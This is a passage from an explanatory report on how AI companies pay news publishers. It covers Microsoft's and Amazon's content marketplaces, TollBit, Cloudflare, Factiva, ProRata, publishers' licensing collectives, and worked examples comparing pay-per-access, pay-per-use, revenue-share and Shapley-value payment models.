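Microsoft's stated principle is to pay for "demonstrated value". Kolar gave the example of a game score, which is worth little because dozens of sites can supply it. A buyer would pay much more for a source that nobody can replace, especially if the user is making an important decision. By this reasoning, the Ohio newspaper's hospital story should earn far more per use than a football result. But a buyer also needs to know in advance roughly what it will owe, which is difficult if the price depends on what each user asks. Kolar admitted that the pricing was "extremely complex" and that Microsoft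 might change the model it launched with.

Kolar's account is hard to reconcile with Frank's promise that publishers will set their own prices. Perhaps a publisher will choose a rate and Microsoft will then measure how much each use contributed. If so, the publisher would only partly control its income, which would depend on Microsoft's measurement at least as much as on the rate.

Yahoo seems to pay more simply. In January 2026 it launched Scout, an AI search engine that answers questions with links to its sources. An anonymous person familiar with Yahoo's role in the marketplace told Digiday that the company pays for content there on a CPM basis, meaning a price per thousand uses, and that publishers receive a share. Neither the price nor the share is public. At a hypothetical CPM of $10, or one cent per use, Yahoo would owe $3 if Scout used the hospital story 300 times, and the newspaper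 would receive part of that. With a single CPM, Yahoo would pay the same for each use of the hospital story as for each use of the football score, so paying for demonstrated value would require different rates for different content.

Microsoft's own share is just as uncertain. In February Frank told Bruell that Microsoft might later take a fee for coordinating deals. In April he told Axios that it would charge a low fee for access to its technology and take no cut of transactions. How Microsoft charges that fee matters to small publishers, because a fixed charge, unlike a commission, could exceed the earnings of a newspaper that sells very little. They have less to worry about if only buyers pay. Frank's statement also leaves unclear whether anyone keeps part of Yahoo's payments. If publishers receive a "share" of those payments, somebody else may be keeping the rest, or the word may only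 describe how publishers divide the whole sum among themselves.

### The pilot by December 2026

Reports differ slightly on how many publishers are taking part in Microsoft's marketplace. Bruell wrote in February that there were eight. Digiday named seven: the Associated Press, Business Insider, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, People Inc., USA Today Co. and Vox Media. Microsoft listed the same seven "among others". The eighth may be Yahoo, since Digiday's source said it both supplies content to the marketplace and buys other publishers' work. Neither Microsoft nor Yahoo has confirmed this.

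The sums were modest at first. Frank said in February that Microsoft had invested more than $10 million, including payments to publishers, and expected to spend more. He did not say how much publishers had received. Even if the eight publishers had received $10 million, they would have averaged $1.25 million each, near the bottom of the $1 million to $5 million a year that OpenAI reportedly offered some publishers for a direct deal.

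Microsoft has talked about expanding its marketplace since February but has shown little evidence of growth. In May, AdExchanger cited Roberts in reporting that the roster had "grown to eight", but Bruell had given the same number three months earlier. Roberts said the long-term goal was to sign up the entire open web. Kolar said in February that Microsoft had begun talking to European publishers, whose contracts might need to be different. Microsoft does not appear to have announced any members outside the United States, and it has not publicly named an eighth US publisher.

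Buyers have been just as slow to appear. Frank told Axios in April that Microsoft was in active talks with other AI platforms, and AdExchanger reported in May that Microsoft had opened the marketplace to other AI companies. Yahoo is still the only outside buyer Microsoft has named. At the end of October, *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) still described Microsoft as testing payment per use.

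Kolar had warned that growth would take time. He planned to add a few publishers, then a few buyers, and adjust the system after each step, because every new participant changes the balance between supply and demand. The slow pace may therefore be deliberate, though outsiders couldn't easily tell if Microsoft had instead invited many AI companies and they had declined.

Yahoo, the marketplace's first external customer, built Scout with Microsoft's grounding technology, so it was already buying the service that delivers the content. A sale to an AI company with no such connection to Microsoft would be better evidence of demand.

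In November Yahoo also agreed to pay a blanket fee for material for Scout from the Internet Licensing Collective, the new name for the organisation behind Really Simple Licensing, according to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. There is no sign that Yahoo has left Microsoft's marketplace, but a search engine has to answer questions about almost anything, and eight publishers cannot cover all of it. Yahoo's decision suggests that buyers will combine several sources of licensed content until one is large enough to meet their needs.

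No participant appears to have disclosed what it earns from the marketplace. People Inc. publishes the most detailed results, but it is hard to infer marketplace income from them. Its digital licensing revenue grew 24% in the third quarter of 2025, partly because of Apple News+ and syndication partners such as YouTube, according to Digiday. The company had only just announced the Microsoft deal, so the marketplace cannot explain much of that increase. Total digital revenue reached $290 million in the second quarter of 2026, up 6% from a year earlier, according to Quartr's *People Incorporated (PPLI) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), but most of this comes from advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, People Inc. named Meta and Apple News as the significant contributors to its licensing income. It would have had good reason to tell its shareholders if Microsoft had been paying comparable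 sums.

### What Amazon has planned, and whether it has launched

The evidence for Amazon's marketplace is still the Amazon Web Services (AWS) slides and anonymous sources that The Information and Bruell cited in February 2026.

The slides placed the marketplace beside Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other developers, and Quick Suite, an AI assistant for office work. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, AWS was describing products publishers could use in their businesses.

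Amazon did not confirm or deny the plan, and told Bruell only that it had "built long-lasting, innovative relationships with publishers". Publishers Weekly expected an announcement the week of the New York event on 10 February, but Amazon made none at the event.

This is fairly good evidence that Amazon was working on a marketplace early in the year, but it does not show who would take part, what they would pay or when the marketplace would open. The marketplace's position on the slides suggests a plausible design, in which a company building an AI tool on AWS could choose a model through Bedrock, add licensed news from the same menu and pay for both on one bill. But AWS was presenting to publishers, many of which might use Bedrock and Quick Suite themselves, so the slides may just have listed products AWS could sell them.

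Amazon might also buy from its own marketplace, as Microsoft does for Copilot. Its shopping assistant, Rufus, could use product reviews, and Amazon already licenses content directly from The New York Times and Reach. It pays Reach according to use, much as a marketplace might. But no public information connects these contracts with the marketplace plan.

Amazon does not appear to have launched its content marketplace by early December 2026. Its annual cloud conference, AWS re:Invent, opened on 30 November with news about AWS Marketplace, a separate, established online store for software and related services. Haranas (2026), in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*, reports that customers can now buy some software there without an AWS account and that AI agents can also make purchases. Neither change lets newspapers list their articles for sale. AWS does let websites charge for individual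 requests through CloudFront, its network for delivering web pages, but this is a tool for collecting payment at a publisher's own site (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). Amazon has not said whether it is still developing its content marketplace or has dropped the idea.

### Why cloud companies want this business

Cloud companies earn money by renting out computing power, and grounding needs a lot of it. Each time a user asks a question, one set of computers has to find the relevant text and another has to run the model. "This is a business," Roberts told AdExchanger's audience, explaining that the marketplace's computing would run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so Microsoft would be paid for that computing whenever an AI tool used a publisher's content.

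Kolar told Digiday that Microsoft's marketplace was for anyone who needed content, including companies that use other clouds, though Microsoft would love everyone to use Azure. If good licensed content is easiest to use on Azure, AI developers have one more reason to choose it over Amazon's or Google's cloud. Microsoft could gain more from winning a cloud customer than from taking a few per cent of what that customer pays a newspaper.

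This would explain why Frank is willing to give up a commission. Amazon made a similar choice in October 2026, when AWS cut its fee on certain consulting and other professional services sold through its software store from 2.5% to 0.5%. Jay Modh, who runs a company that sells through the store, predicted that Amazon would earn much more as a result, partly because customers would use more of its cloud (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Marketplace Lowers Partner Fees In ‘Game-Changer’ Channel Move*). Modh benefits from the lower fee, and articles are very different from consulting. But any cloud company that runs a store can afford to charge sellers very little if their products bring in customers for its computers.

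Microsoft also sells grounding as a service. Its Web IQ tools, presented in June 2026, supply AI systems with current pages, news, images and videos from the web. Copilot and ChatGPT already used them, according to Microsoft's *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* (2026), and the stock exchange company Nasdaq was adding them to its software for company boards. Microsoft says premium content improves Copilot's answers, and Web IQ would be more valuable if it could also reach articles behind paywalls. A marketplace is a lawful way to obtain such articles for many customers at once.

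The June announcement promised "new economic models" for the web but did not mention the marketplace. It offered website owners advertising tools and reports on when AI systems cite them. Microsoft has not said publicly whether publishers receive anything when Web IQ supplies their pages to ChatGPT. OpenAI would be an obvious buyer in the marketplace because it already gets grounding from Microsoft and has far more users than Scout, but there is no public sign that it buys content there.

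Search advertising may be another motive. Brian Wieser, an advertising analyst, told Digiday that Microsoft needs strong relationships with media companies because advertising pays for search. He thought Microsoft saw a chance to become the dominant software company again. Google beat Microsoft in conventional search, and Microsoft would like to do better in AI search, where the quality of an answer depends partly on the articles behind it. Frank is in charge of making money from Microsoft's AI products and announced the marketplace on the company's advertising website, which both fit this motive.

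Microsoft runs the marketplace and is also its main buyer, so it is hard to accept Frank's statement to Axios that the company has no "conflicting interests about operating as a platform". If Microsoft takes no commission, it gains nothing directly when prices rise, and it pays more for Copilot's content.

The company's advice about crawlers also deserves some caution. Kolar told AdExchanger's audience that four out of five websites block AI bots, which makes them invisible to AI assistants, and urged publishers and retailers to let the bots in. Roberts recommended blocking every crawler first and then deciding which to admit. People Inc. admits 38 and blocks more than 30,000 a day. Roberts thought he and Kolar agreed, because Kolar was mainly addressing shops that want chatbots to recommend their products. For a publisher that hopes to sell articles through the marketplace, Roberts's advice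 is better, because a start-up has little reason to pay for the hospital story if its crawler can fetch the page for free.

### Could Amazon refuse to host unlicensed content?

Blocking depends on publishers recognising each crawler, which is hard when the operator disguises it. The publishing consultant Scott Messer told Digiday that Amazon could instead act against the crawler's owner, by adding a rule to AWS contracts against "using stolen content on our servers". The contracts already forbid customers to run services that infringe intellectual property, such as the piracy site the Pirate Bay. An AI company that broke the new rule might lose its whole account, and if its website, databases and models all ran on AWS, it would have to move everything or shut down.

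The threat would work faster than a lawsuit, and AI companies would find it harder to ignore than a robots.txt file. It would also help Amazon's marketplace, because customers that could no longer use scraped articles would need somewhere to buy licensed ones.

But Amazon would have to decide which content was stolen. Judges have not agreed on when AI companies need permission, and two of them found training highly transformative in 2025. A customer could reply that its copying was fair use, and Amazon would risk losing it over a claim that a court might later reject. AI developers are also some of the most valuable cloud customers. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through Bedrock, for example, and would be reluctant to threaten a partner of that size. A smaller developer could move to another cloud unless Microsoft and Google adopted the same rule.

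Messer's idea is more realistic for flagrant cases, such as a company that bypasses paywalls and resells the articles. Amazon could act against a company like that without first settling whether AI training is fair use. Amazon has not publicly proposed this.

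## What do independent marketplaces and publishers' collectives offer?

Start-ups, a business-news archive and publishers' own collectives also sell journalism for AI use. A small newspaper can join several of them for free without waiting for Microsoft or Amazon. Together they have signed up thousands of publishers but have named very few paying AI companies. The clearest example of a paying company is Yahoo, the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit that negotiates for more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners.

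### Tolls on crawlers

The start-up TollBit charges AI companies for fetching pages. When a crawler that TollBit recognises requests the Ohio newspaper's story about the maternity ward, the newspaper's site redirects it to a TollBit paywall. The crawler receives a message that it needs authorisation, according to TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free*. To get the story, the crawler's operator can open an account, accept the newspaper's rates and fetch the page. TollBit then pays the newspaper through Stripe, a payments company, in the first days of the following month, according to TollBit's setup guide.

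The newspaper decides whether to charge and how much. It can set different prices for crawling a page to summarize it and for displaying its full text, and it can exclude some material, according to an article from the newsletter Crazy Stupid Tech that the German-language *Briefing 266* quotes. Newsweek's rate per thousand pages does not appear to be public.

Joining TollBit is free, and the company says installation should take less than half an hour. It has been even simpler for newspapers on Arc XP, The Washington Post's publishing platform, since April 2026, when Arc XP built in TollBit's tools, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*. Over 3,000 publishers and websites use TollBit, according to *No Free Crawls*, in which Akamai, a company that delivers web pages for publishers, announced a partnership with TollBit.

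Membership is a poor guide to income, though, because a publisher can use TollBit's free tools just to see which bots visit its site. TollBit sent AI bots to its paywall more than 2.6 billion times in the first half of 2026. Bots can leave the paywall without paying, so this figure reflects AI companies' demand for pages rather than their purchases.

Cloudflare is better placed to charge AI crawlers, because many websites already route their traffic through its servers. A publisher in its Pay Per Crawl programme sets a price of at least $0.001 a page, which can vary with the content. When an AI crawler requests the hospital story, Cloudflare blocks the request and sends back the price with the standard web code 402, "payment required". The crawler can give up or resend the request with an agreement to pay. If it resends the request, Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge, then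 later bills the AI company and pays the newspaper. Cloudflare has not published its take rate, the share of each payment that a marketplace operator keeps.

Rijo describes the strengths and weaknesses of this arrangement, drawing on a guide from Prebid, an organisation known for its open-source advertising software. A publisher can check every charge against its own server logs, unlike the figures in Microsoft's usage reports. But Cloudflare charges when an AI company fetches a page, not each time the company uses it. If the company keeps a copy of the hospital story on Wednesday, it can answer Thursday's question from that copy without paying the newspaper again. At the minimum price, the story would have earned a tenth of a cent before Cloudflare's share.

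TollBit's separate prices for summaries and full text deal with part of this problem, since a publisher can charge more for the use that is more likely to replace a visit. But once a page has left its server, the newspaper can't tell from its logs what the buyer does with it, so it must rely on the buyer to keep to the use the buyer paid for.

Pay Per Crawl has also been slow to open. In 2025 Will Allen, a vice-president of product at Cloudflare, said the company had no timeline for a wider release, according to Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block*. In November 2026 Prebid's guide still described it as a closed beta, open only to selected users. Cloudflare has not named any crawlers that pay through it.

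Human Native, the start-up that Cloudflare bought, ran a marketplace where owners of text, images and other material could license it to AI developers. The purchase makes sense because a toll on crawlers earns money only from the pages they request, while a developer training a model may prefer to buy a whole archive in a usable format, with the permissions already settled. Human Native gave Cloudflare experience in selling such collections, but there are no public figures for what publishers have earned through Human Native.

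### An archive for business customers

Factiva has an advantage over the tolls because it had paying customers before it began to sell AI rights. It supplies news and data to hundreds of companies and has relationships with more than 30,000 sources. Dow Jones, which owns Factiva, asked those sources for permission to use their articles in AI products. It began talking to publishers about sharing revenue in 2023, according to Axios' *Dow Jones expands AI marketplace to nearly 5,000 publishers*, published in February 2025.

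Smart Summary, one of the resulting products, writes short summaries from articles whose publishers have agreed. If an analyst at a bank asks for the latest news about hospitals in Ohio, the software finds relevant articles, including the one about the maternity ward, and summarises them. Factiva can trace the summary back to its sources, so it can identify which publishers to pay. The amounts they receive are not public.

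Factiva may suit local and specialist publishers whose articles interest a few people a great deal. Few chatbot users will ask about the closure of a hospital ward, for example, but an investor who has lent money to the hospital would want to know about it. A business customer also has a stronger reason to pay than someone using a free chatbot, because it may have to show where its information came from and that it had the right to use it.

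The number of publishers that had granted Factiva AI rights rose from about 2,000 in the summer of 2024 to nearly 5,000 by February 2025. A year later, Bruell reported a total of more than 8,100 news sources. The figures may not be directly comparable, since one publisher can own several sources, but the growth is clear. Even so, the total was little more than a quarter of the 30,000 sources Factiva worked with.

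The buyers are mostly companies that use AI in their own work, such as banks, rather than developers of the leading models. In February 2025 Dow Jones was not licensing other publishers' material to any AI company. Its chief executive, Almar Latour, said, "That's coming," but there is still no public sign of such a sale to a company like OpenAI.

Dow Jones owns both Factiva and The Wall Street Journal, so the Journal featuring Factiva in February is not independent evidence that the service is important. Their parent company, News Corp, earns money when businesses license other publishers' articles through Factiva, but it negotiates directly with OpenAI and Meta to license its own.

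### Half the revenue from an AI answer

ProRata, another start-up, builds its own AI product and shares the income with publishers. In early 2025 the product was a search engine that answered questions only from licensed content, and ProRata promised publishers a share of subscription revenue. It has since concentrated on a search box that publishers can put on their own websites, according to the Reuters Institute. Readers can ask about the article on the page or anything else, and the answer may draw on content from any publisher that has an agreement with ProRata.

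The revenue comes from advertisements inside the search box. ProRata gives half of it to the publishers whose work contributed to the answer, in proportion to how much each contributed. Suppose a reader of a parenting magazine asks the box about giving birth in rural Ohio, and the advertisement beside the answer earns four cents. ProRata would set aside two cents for publishers. If its software calculated that half the answer came from the hospital story, the newspaper would receive one cent, even though the reader never visited its site. The magazine can also earn money for hosting the advertisement or for selling it.

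A half share is generous, but the amount being shared is unknown and probably small. ProRata had signed more than 200 partners with almost 1,500 publications, yet only about 150 of those publications had installed the search box. Most were therefore supplying answers for the few sites that carried it. ProRata has a strong incentive to get more sites to install it, because it earns nothing from advertising until readers use the product.

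Publishers also depend on how ProRata calculates each source's contribution to an answer. One sentence giving the date of a maternity ward's closure could matter more to a pregnant reader than three paragraphs of general advice from a health magazine, but a system that measured only how much of the answer came from each source would pay the magazine more.

Unlike a content marketplace, ProRata offers publishers only one AI buyer, itself. A publisher that joins can earn money from ProRata's search box, although joining does not help it sell to OpenAI, Meta or any other AI company. But it does not have to wait for one of them to agree to a price. Annelies Jansen, ProRata's chief business officer, told the Reuters Institute that publishers had not minded seeing competitors' work in answers on their own sites, since they preferred that to losing readers to ChatGPT.

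### One fee for thousands of publishers

Under a collective licence, a buyer pays one fee to use the work of many publishers, who divide the money by agreed rules. According to the *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) from the News/Media Alliance, a US trade association for publishers, the organisation that runs the licence acts as the licensor, unlike an agent who helps a publisher license its own work. The organisation must divide royalties fairly and openly, often according to actual use.

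Really Simple Licensing (RSL) set up a collective of this kind in September 2025 and renamed it the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) when it announced Yahoo's licence on 12 November 2026. The collective had about 1,500 media members earlier in the year, according to the Reuters Institute. By November it had more than 3,000 "media brands, content owners and publishing platforms", according to a press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). The members include the Guardian, the Associated Press, People Inc. and Reddit.

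A website owner can join the RSL collective by posting a file of machine-readable licensing terms that says the site is a member. Membership is free. RSL keeps a percentage of licence fees to cover its costs but makes no profit, according to John Boyden, its head of partnerships. He compared this to ASCAP, which licenses music for American songwriters and publishers, but did not give the percentage (Veseling, 2026, *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*). Publishers can leave after a month, and members can also sign direct deals and sell through marketplaces.

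These easy terms help explain how the collective grew so quickly, but they may make its licence less attractive to buyers. A member can withdraw articles at any time, or opt out of a licence with a particular AI company. An AI company that pays for thousands of publishers' work therefore can't be sure that the most useful articles will still be included next month. If the biggest members sold their work separately for more money, the collective would have less to offer on behalf of the small ones.

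Yahoo pays a single fee for Scout to use the collective's content. Doug Leeds, co-founder of the ILC, would not tell Guaglione how much, but said it was tied to "demand-side revenue", which seems to mean the money the AI product makes. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, a start-up with revenue of $200,000 would pay $10,000, and a company with revenue of $200 million would pay $10 million. Leeds argued that this lets new companies enter the market while giving publishers more as those companies grow. He also said "the percentage scales", which may mean that larger companies pay a higher rate, or only that the same rate brings in more money.

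Unless the contract sets a minimum payment, a fee that depends on revenue would earn publishers very little from an AI product that answered millions of questions before it made money from the answers. Many of the product's users might already have stopped visiting newspapers' sites by then.

On the day of the Yahoo announcement, Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. It based this on an economic model and the current revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company appears to have taken a licence from the collective, so the estimate is more useful as an opening position for negotiations than as a forecast.

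### How the collective divides Yahoo's money

The collective used Spotify's system for paying musicians as a starting point for its rules, but Leeds told Guaglione that "a song is a song is a song", whereas web content varies much more. Listeners play a song in much the same way each time, while an AI search engine might quote several paragraphs of an article or use it only to check a date.

Under the rules, payment depends on how an AI product uses the content and whether it credits the publisher. Guaglione explains that an AI company might pay less for using an article to check a fact than for displaying detailed election results and naming the Associated Press as their source.

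A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose that Yahoo's fee leaves $100,000 to divide for one month, and that the collective gives one point for checking a fact and three for displaying content with a credit. (The real sums and weights may be quite different.) During the month, Scout displays the Ohio newspaper's hospital story 300 times with a credit, and checks facts against it another 100 times. The newspaper earns 900 points for the first use and 100 for the second. If all the publishers together earned 10 million points, its share would be

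$100,000 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $10.

The newspaper would earn less if Scout used other publishers' work more. If the total rose to 20 million points and the fee didn't change, the same 400 uses would bring in $5. Publishers in a collective compete for shares of a fixed sum, while a publisher that charges for each use earns the same amount no matter how often the buyer uses other publishers' work.

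But a collective licence with a single fee can also reward publishers for being cited without giving the AI company a financial reason to withhold credit. A company that pays for each citation can save money by citing fewer sources. Yahoo would save nothing by leaving out the newspaper's name, because that would only move money from the newspaper to other members.

Leeds contrasted the collective with "another black-box payment experiment". The collective's rules for dividing money may well be clearer than Microsoft's idea of "demonstrated value", but publishers that haven't joined cannot judge whether $10 is realistic for the newspaper as long as Yahoo's fee is secret.

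Yahoo is also an unusual first customer. It publishes a lot of content itself, and Veseling listed it among the collective's members in April, seven months before it became a licensee. Its decision to pay the collective as well as buy through Microsoft's marketplace suggests that it takes licensing seriously, but is weaker evidence that an AI company with no publishing business or existing connection to the collective would do the same.

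### National collectives in Britain and Denmark

Britain already has a collective licensing system, which publishers hope to extend to AI. The Copyright Licensing Agency sells licences that let businesses, schools and public bodies copy published work. It passes the money to its member organisations, which pay authors, publishers and artists. One member is Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), a non-profit owned by four publishing trade associations. PLS paid publishers £48 million in 2024–25 from all its licensing and permissions work, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*.

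In March 2026 PLS invited publishers to opt in to a new licence for generative AI. Any publisher of magazines, digital news, books or academic work can take part, even if it doesn't belong to PLS. Publishers choose which works to offer and whether AI companies may use them for training, for fine-tuning or for answering questions through retrieval, according to *AI and Publishing*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The works go into an online store built by the Copyright Licensing Agency, and AI companies pay a fee for access. Publishers can still make direct deals.

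The British licence covers training as well as grounding, so it could be useful to a publisher with a large archive and little breaking news, if AI companies will pay for material they may already have copied.

In *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026), Tom West, who runs PLS, gave three reasons to expect customers. Publishers are blocking more crawlers, which makes good material harder to get for free. AI companies want to avoid lawsuits. They also need human writing as the web fills up with what West called "crap". The third reason is less convincing than the first two, because every AI company benefits from a healthy supply of journalism, even if only its competitors pay for it.

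No customer had appeared by autumn 2026. The scheme was already late. Its organisers had first planned to offer the licence in the third quarter of 2025, according to STM Publishing News' *PLS and ALCS Agree to Development of Pioneering CLA Generative AI Licence*. In its account of a publishing conference that autumn, PLS called collective licensing "a possible route" through the complexity of selling to AI companies and named no licensee (Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026*).

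PLS has made more progress with organisations that use AI at work. Publishers approved an addition to the existing licences for businesses and public bodies, which now let employees copy published text into AI prompts. According to *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026), from ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, PLS asked publishers in July 2026 about extending this permission to schools and universities, though not for training models. The Copyright Clearance Center (2026), a US collective licensing organisation, announced similar rights for universities in March. It also planned pay-per-use licences, starting with summaries.

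These organisations have the same advantage as Factiva. A university that already pays every year for the right to copy articles can easily add AI to its licence, and it has no plans to compete with the publishers. But when a lecturer pastes an article into a chatbot under one of these licences, the chatbot's developer pays nothing because the university pays for the licence.

Denmark has gone further than Britain in uniting its publishers. Its collective, founded in 2021, represents almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the extracts they show in search results, although it still disagrees with Google about the price. ProRata has agreed to build a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content.

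The large AI developers have been much harder to persuade. Karen Rønde, the collective's chief executive, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google did not dispute having trained on Danish journalism but refused to pay for it. In February 2026 the collective announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. The Danish case suggests that a large membership is not enough for the ILC to succeed, since OpenAI still does not buy even though nearly every publisher in the country can refuse to sell separately. However, Denmark is a small market, and OpenAI might find it harder to do without 3,000 international brands than without one country's newspapers.

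### Terms, membership and buyers

| Seller | Who sets the terms | Who can join | Latest membership figure | AI buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TollBit | Each publisher sets its own rates | Any website | Over 3,000 publishers and websites | Unclear |
| Cloudflare Pay Per Crawl | Each publisher, from $0.001 a page | Selected websites that use Cloudflare | Not public | None named |
| Factiva | Dow Jones and the publisher agree on them | News sources that grant AI rights | Over 8,100 sources | Business customers |
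| ProRata | ProRata offers half the advertising revenue | Publishers that sign an agreement | Over 200 partners, almost 1,500 publications | ProRata itself |
| Internet Licensing Collective | The collective negotiates for its members | Publishers and other website owners | Over 3,000 brands and other members | Yahoo |
| PLS generative AI licence | PLS and its partners; publishers choose the permitted uses | Publishers of all kinds and sizes | Not public | None named |

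Publishers have the most control over prices on TollBit and Cloudflare, but these are also where it is hardest to identify an AI company that pays. Yahoo instead chose a collective that negotiates one fee for everybody. Yahoo is only one buyer, so this may be a coincidence. But it had a practical reason to prefer a single fee, because it would struggle to budget for thousands of prices that publishers could change at will.

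The Ohio newspaper could use several schemes at once. It could join the ILC to earn a share of Yahoo's fee, use TollBit to charge crawlers whose owners have no licence, and offer its archive to Factiva's business customers. It would need to exempt Yahoo's crawler from TollBit's charges, or Yahoo might have to pay twice for the same story. The newspaper would also have to track which rights it had sold to whom, though it has no lawyer on its staff and might earn only a few dollars a month from these schemes.

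## Can a marketplace set a common price for content?

AI companies and publishers could agree on what to count when an AI product uses an article, and perhaps on how to count it. They are unlikely to agree on one price, because an article may be worth a lot to one buyer and nothing to another, and because many articles have cheap substitutes. So far they have not settled what to count. The Ohio newspaper could charge one company for fetching its hospital story, charge another for quoting it, and take a share of a third company's revenue, but it could not easily tell in advance which would pay best.

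### Four ways to charge

Rijo reports that Prebid's November 2026 guide, by Anton Nashkerskyi of Sigma Software and Krish Arvapally of Dappier, defines four payment models by who pays and what triggers the charge. Under pay per access, an AI company pays for each page its crawler fetches. Under pay per use, a buyer pays for a permitted use, such as summarising or displaying a page. Under a revenue share, an AI product divides part of its revenue among publishers based on its own measure of each publisher's contribution. The fourth model is the direct deal.

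| Model | What triggers payment | Who measures it | Who bears the risk | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per access | A crawler fetches a page | The publisher's site or its delivery network | The buyer, which may never use the page | One fetch can supply any number of answers |
| Pay per use | The buyer uses the content in a permitted way | The buyer or the marketplace | The publisher, whose income depends on demand | The publisher cannot easily check the count |
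| Revenue share | The AI product earns money | The AI product or a collective | The publisher, if the product earns little | Heavy use can still bring in very little |
| Direct deal | The contract, often on fixed dates | Nobody needs to, if the fee is flat | The buyer if use is low, the publisher if it is high | Mostly the largest publishers can get one |

A buyer that pays per access has to pay before it knows whether a page will help. The marketing software company AirOps studied more than 548,000 pages and found that about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved appeared in its final answers, according to Pachal. At that rate, a buyer would pay for nearly seven pages for every one it used. Under pay per use, it would pay only for the page it used, and the publishers of the others would receive nothing.

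Pay per use and revenue sharing can overlap, because how a company measures an article's contribution is separate from where the money comes from. The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content, Part Two* (2026) gives ProRata as an example of payment for each query that advertisers fund, and adds that subscriptions could fund the same payments.

A flat fee is the easiest to budget for, but many direct deals also promise links, which have been losing value. Digital Content Next cites TollBit data showing that click-through rates for publishers with direct deals fell from 8.8% to 1.3% during 2025. If the number of links stayed the same, a publisher that accepted a lower fee in return for readers would have lost about 85% of those readers.

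Pachal sees the industry moving towards pay per use. Cloudflare introduced a version of this in July 2026 with two AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com, although Prebid's guide still lists Pay Per Crawl too. These first two partners pay by different methods, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare stops charging AI per crawl and starts paying per answer*. Ceramic.ai pays per query.

### An invented example

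Suppose AI companies fetch a health magazine's childbirth guide 1,000 times in one month and use it in 50,000 answers. The article, traffic and prices in this example are invented, except for Cloudflare's minimum of $0.001 a page. Earnings are shown before any intermediary takes its share.

| Model | Terms | Calculation | The article earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per access | $0.001 a fetch | 1,000 × $0.001 | $1 a month |
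| Pay per use | $5 CPM | 50,000 ÷ 1,000 × $5 | $250 a month |
| Revenue share | $1 million a month for 100 million weighted uses | 50,000 ÷ 100 million × $1 million | $500 a month |
| Direct deal | $1 million a year for 100,000 articles | $1 million ÷ 100,000 | $10 a year |

Different terms would change the ranking. If the AI product in the third row became twice as popular without earning more, weighted uses would rise to 200 million and the article would earn $250, the same as under pay per use. The direct deal pays poorly for this article because it pays the same for every article, including those no chatbot uses. At a $5 CPM, the magazine would have to sell 200 million uses a year, or 2,000 per article, to match its $1 million fee. A publisher with a large archive that few people ask about would do better with the flat fee.

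Pay per access earns the magazine only $1 partly because AI companies cache the page, meaning they keep a copy to reuse. In the example, each fetch supplies 50 answers. If the companies fetched the page for every answer, the magazine would earn $50. If a single company supplied all 50,000 answers, it would pay 3 cents for the month by fetching the page once a day, or a tenth of a cent by fetching it only once.

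Anthony Katsur, who runs the IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, says it is a misconception that AI crawlers never return to a page. But AdExchanger's *Behind the IAB Tech Lab's New Initiative to Deal With AI Scraping* points out that a few repeat visits can't match earning money from every reader. Crawlers also have more reason to return to a developing news story than to a guide that changes once a year. Cloudflare plans to tell crawlers when a page has not changed so that they can skip it, which would save computing power and bandwidth but, under pay per access, would also lose publishers a payment for each skipped fetch.

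The magazine could raise its price, but to earn $250 from 30 fetches it would have to charge $8.33 per fetch, and few buyers would pay that for a page they might not use. Those that did would keep their copies longer. Pay per access therefore works well for charging for the load that crawlers put on a website, but poorly for answers.

### Paying for value

Under a single CPM, a football score costs the same as an investigation. Pay per value is meant to avoid this. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at the advertising company Raptive, says the payment depends on how much a piece of content contributed to a query and how much the query was worth. He calls it "the most complicated but by far the best model", according to Briefly's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?*, a summary of a Digiday article.

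An AI company could estimate what a query is worth from the advertising or subscription income it brings in. This might not favour the journalism publishers have in mind. *Briefly* gives the example of a deeply reported investigation that costs more than football scores. But a question about football might attract a betting advertisement, while few advertisers want to appear beside news of a maternity ward closing.

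Measuring a source's contribution is even harder because the amount of text an answer takes from it is a poor guide to its importance. A better method is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a sum that several parties have earned together. The calculation adds the sources to an answer one at a time, records how much each improves it, and averages those improvements over every possible order. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a scheme from the search start-up Parallel that estimates Shapley values to set payments to publishers when AI agents use their work.

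Suppose the pregnant woman in Ohio asks whether the county hospital's maternity ward will be open in April and, if not, how far away the next one is. Only the newspaper has reported the closure, and two online directories list the next hospital. An answer to both questions is worth 12 cents to the AI company, and an incomplete answer nothing. The three sources can arrive in six orders. The newspaper completes the answer in four of them and each directory completes it in one, so the newspaper gets 8 cents and the directories get 2 cents each.

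If a local radio station then reports the closure too, each half of the answer has two sources, and all four sources get 3 cents. The newspaper's payment falls from 8 cents to 3, although its reporter did the original work. Under a cruder test, which removes one source at a time and checks whether the answer gets worse, no source would now earn anything, because each has a substitute.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Three sources can form eight combinations, counting the empty one, but 20 sources can form more than a million, and the AI company might have to generate and grade an answer for each. When the payment is a few cents, the company can afford only a rough estimate.

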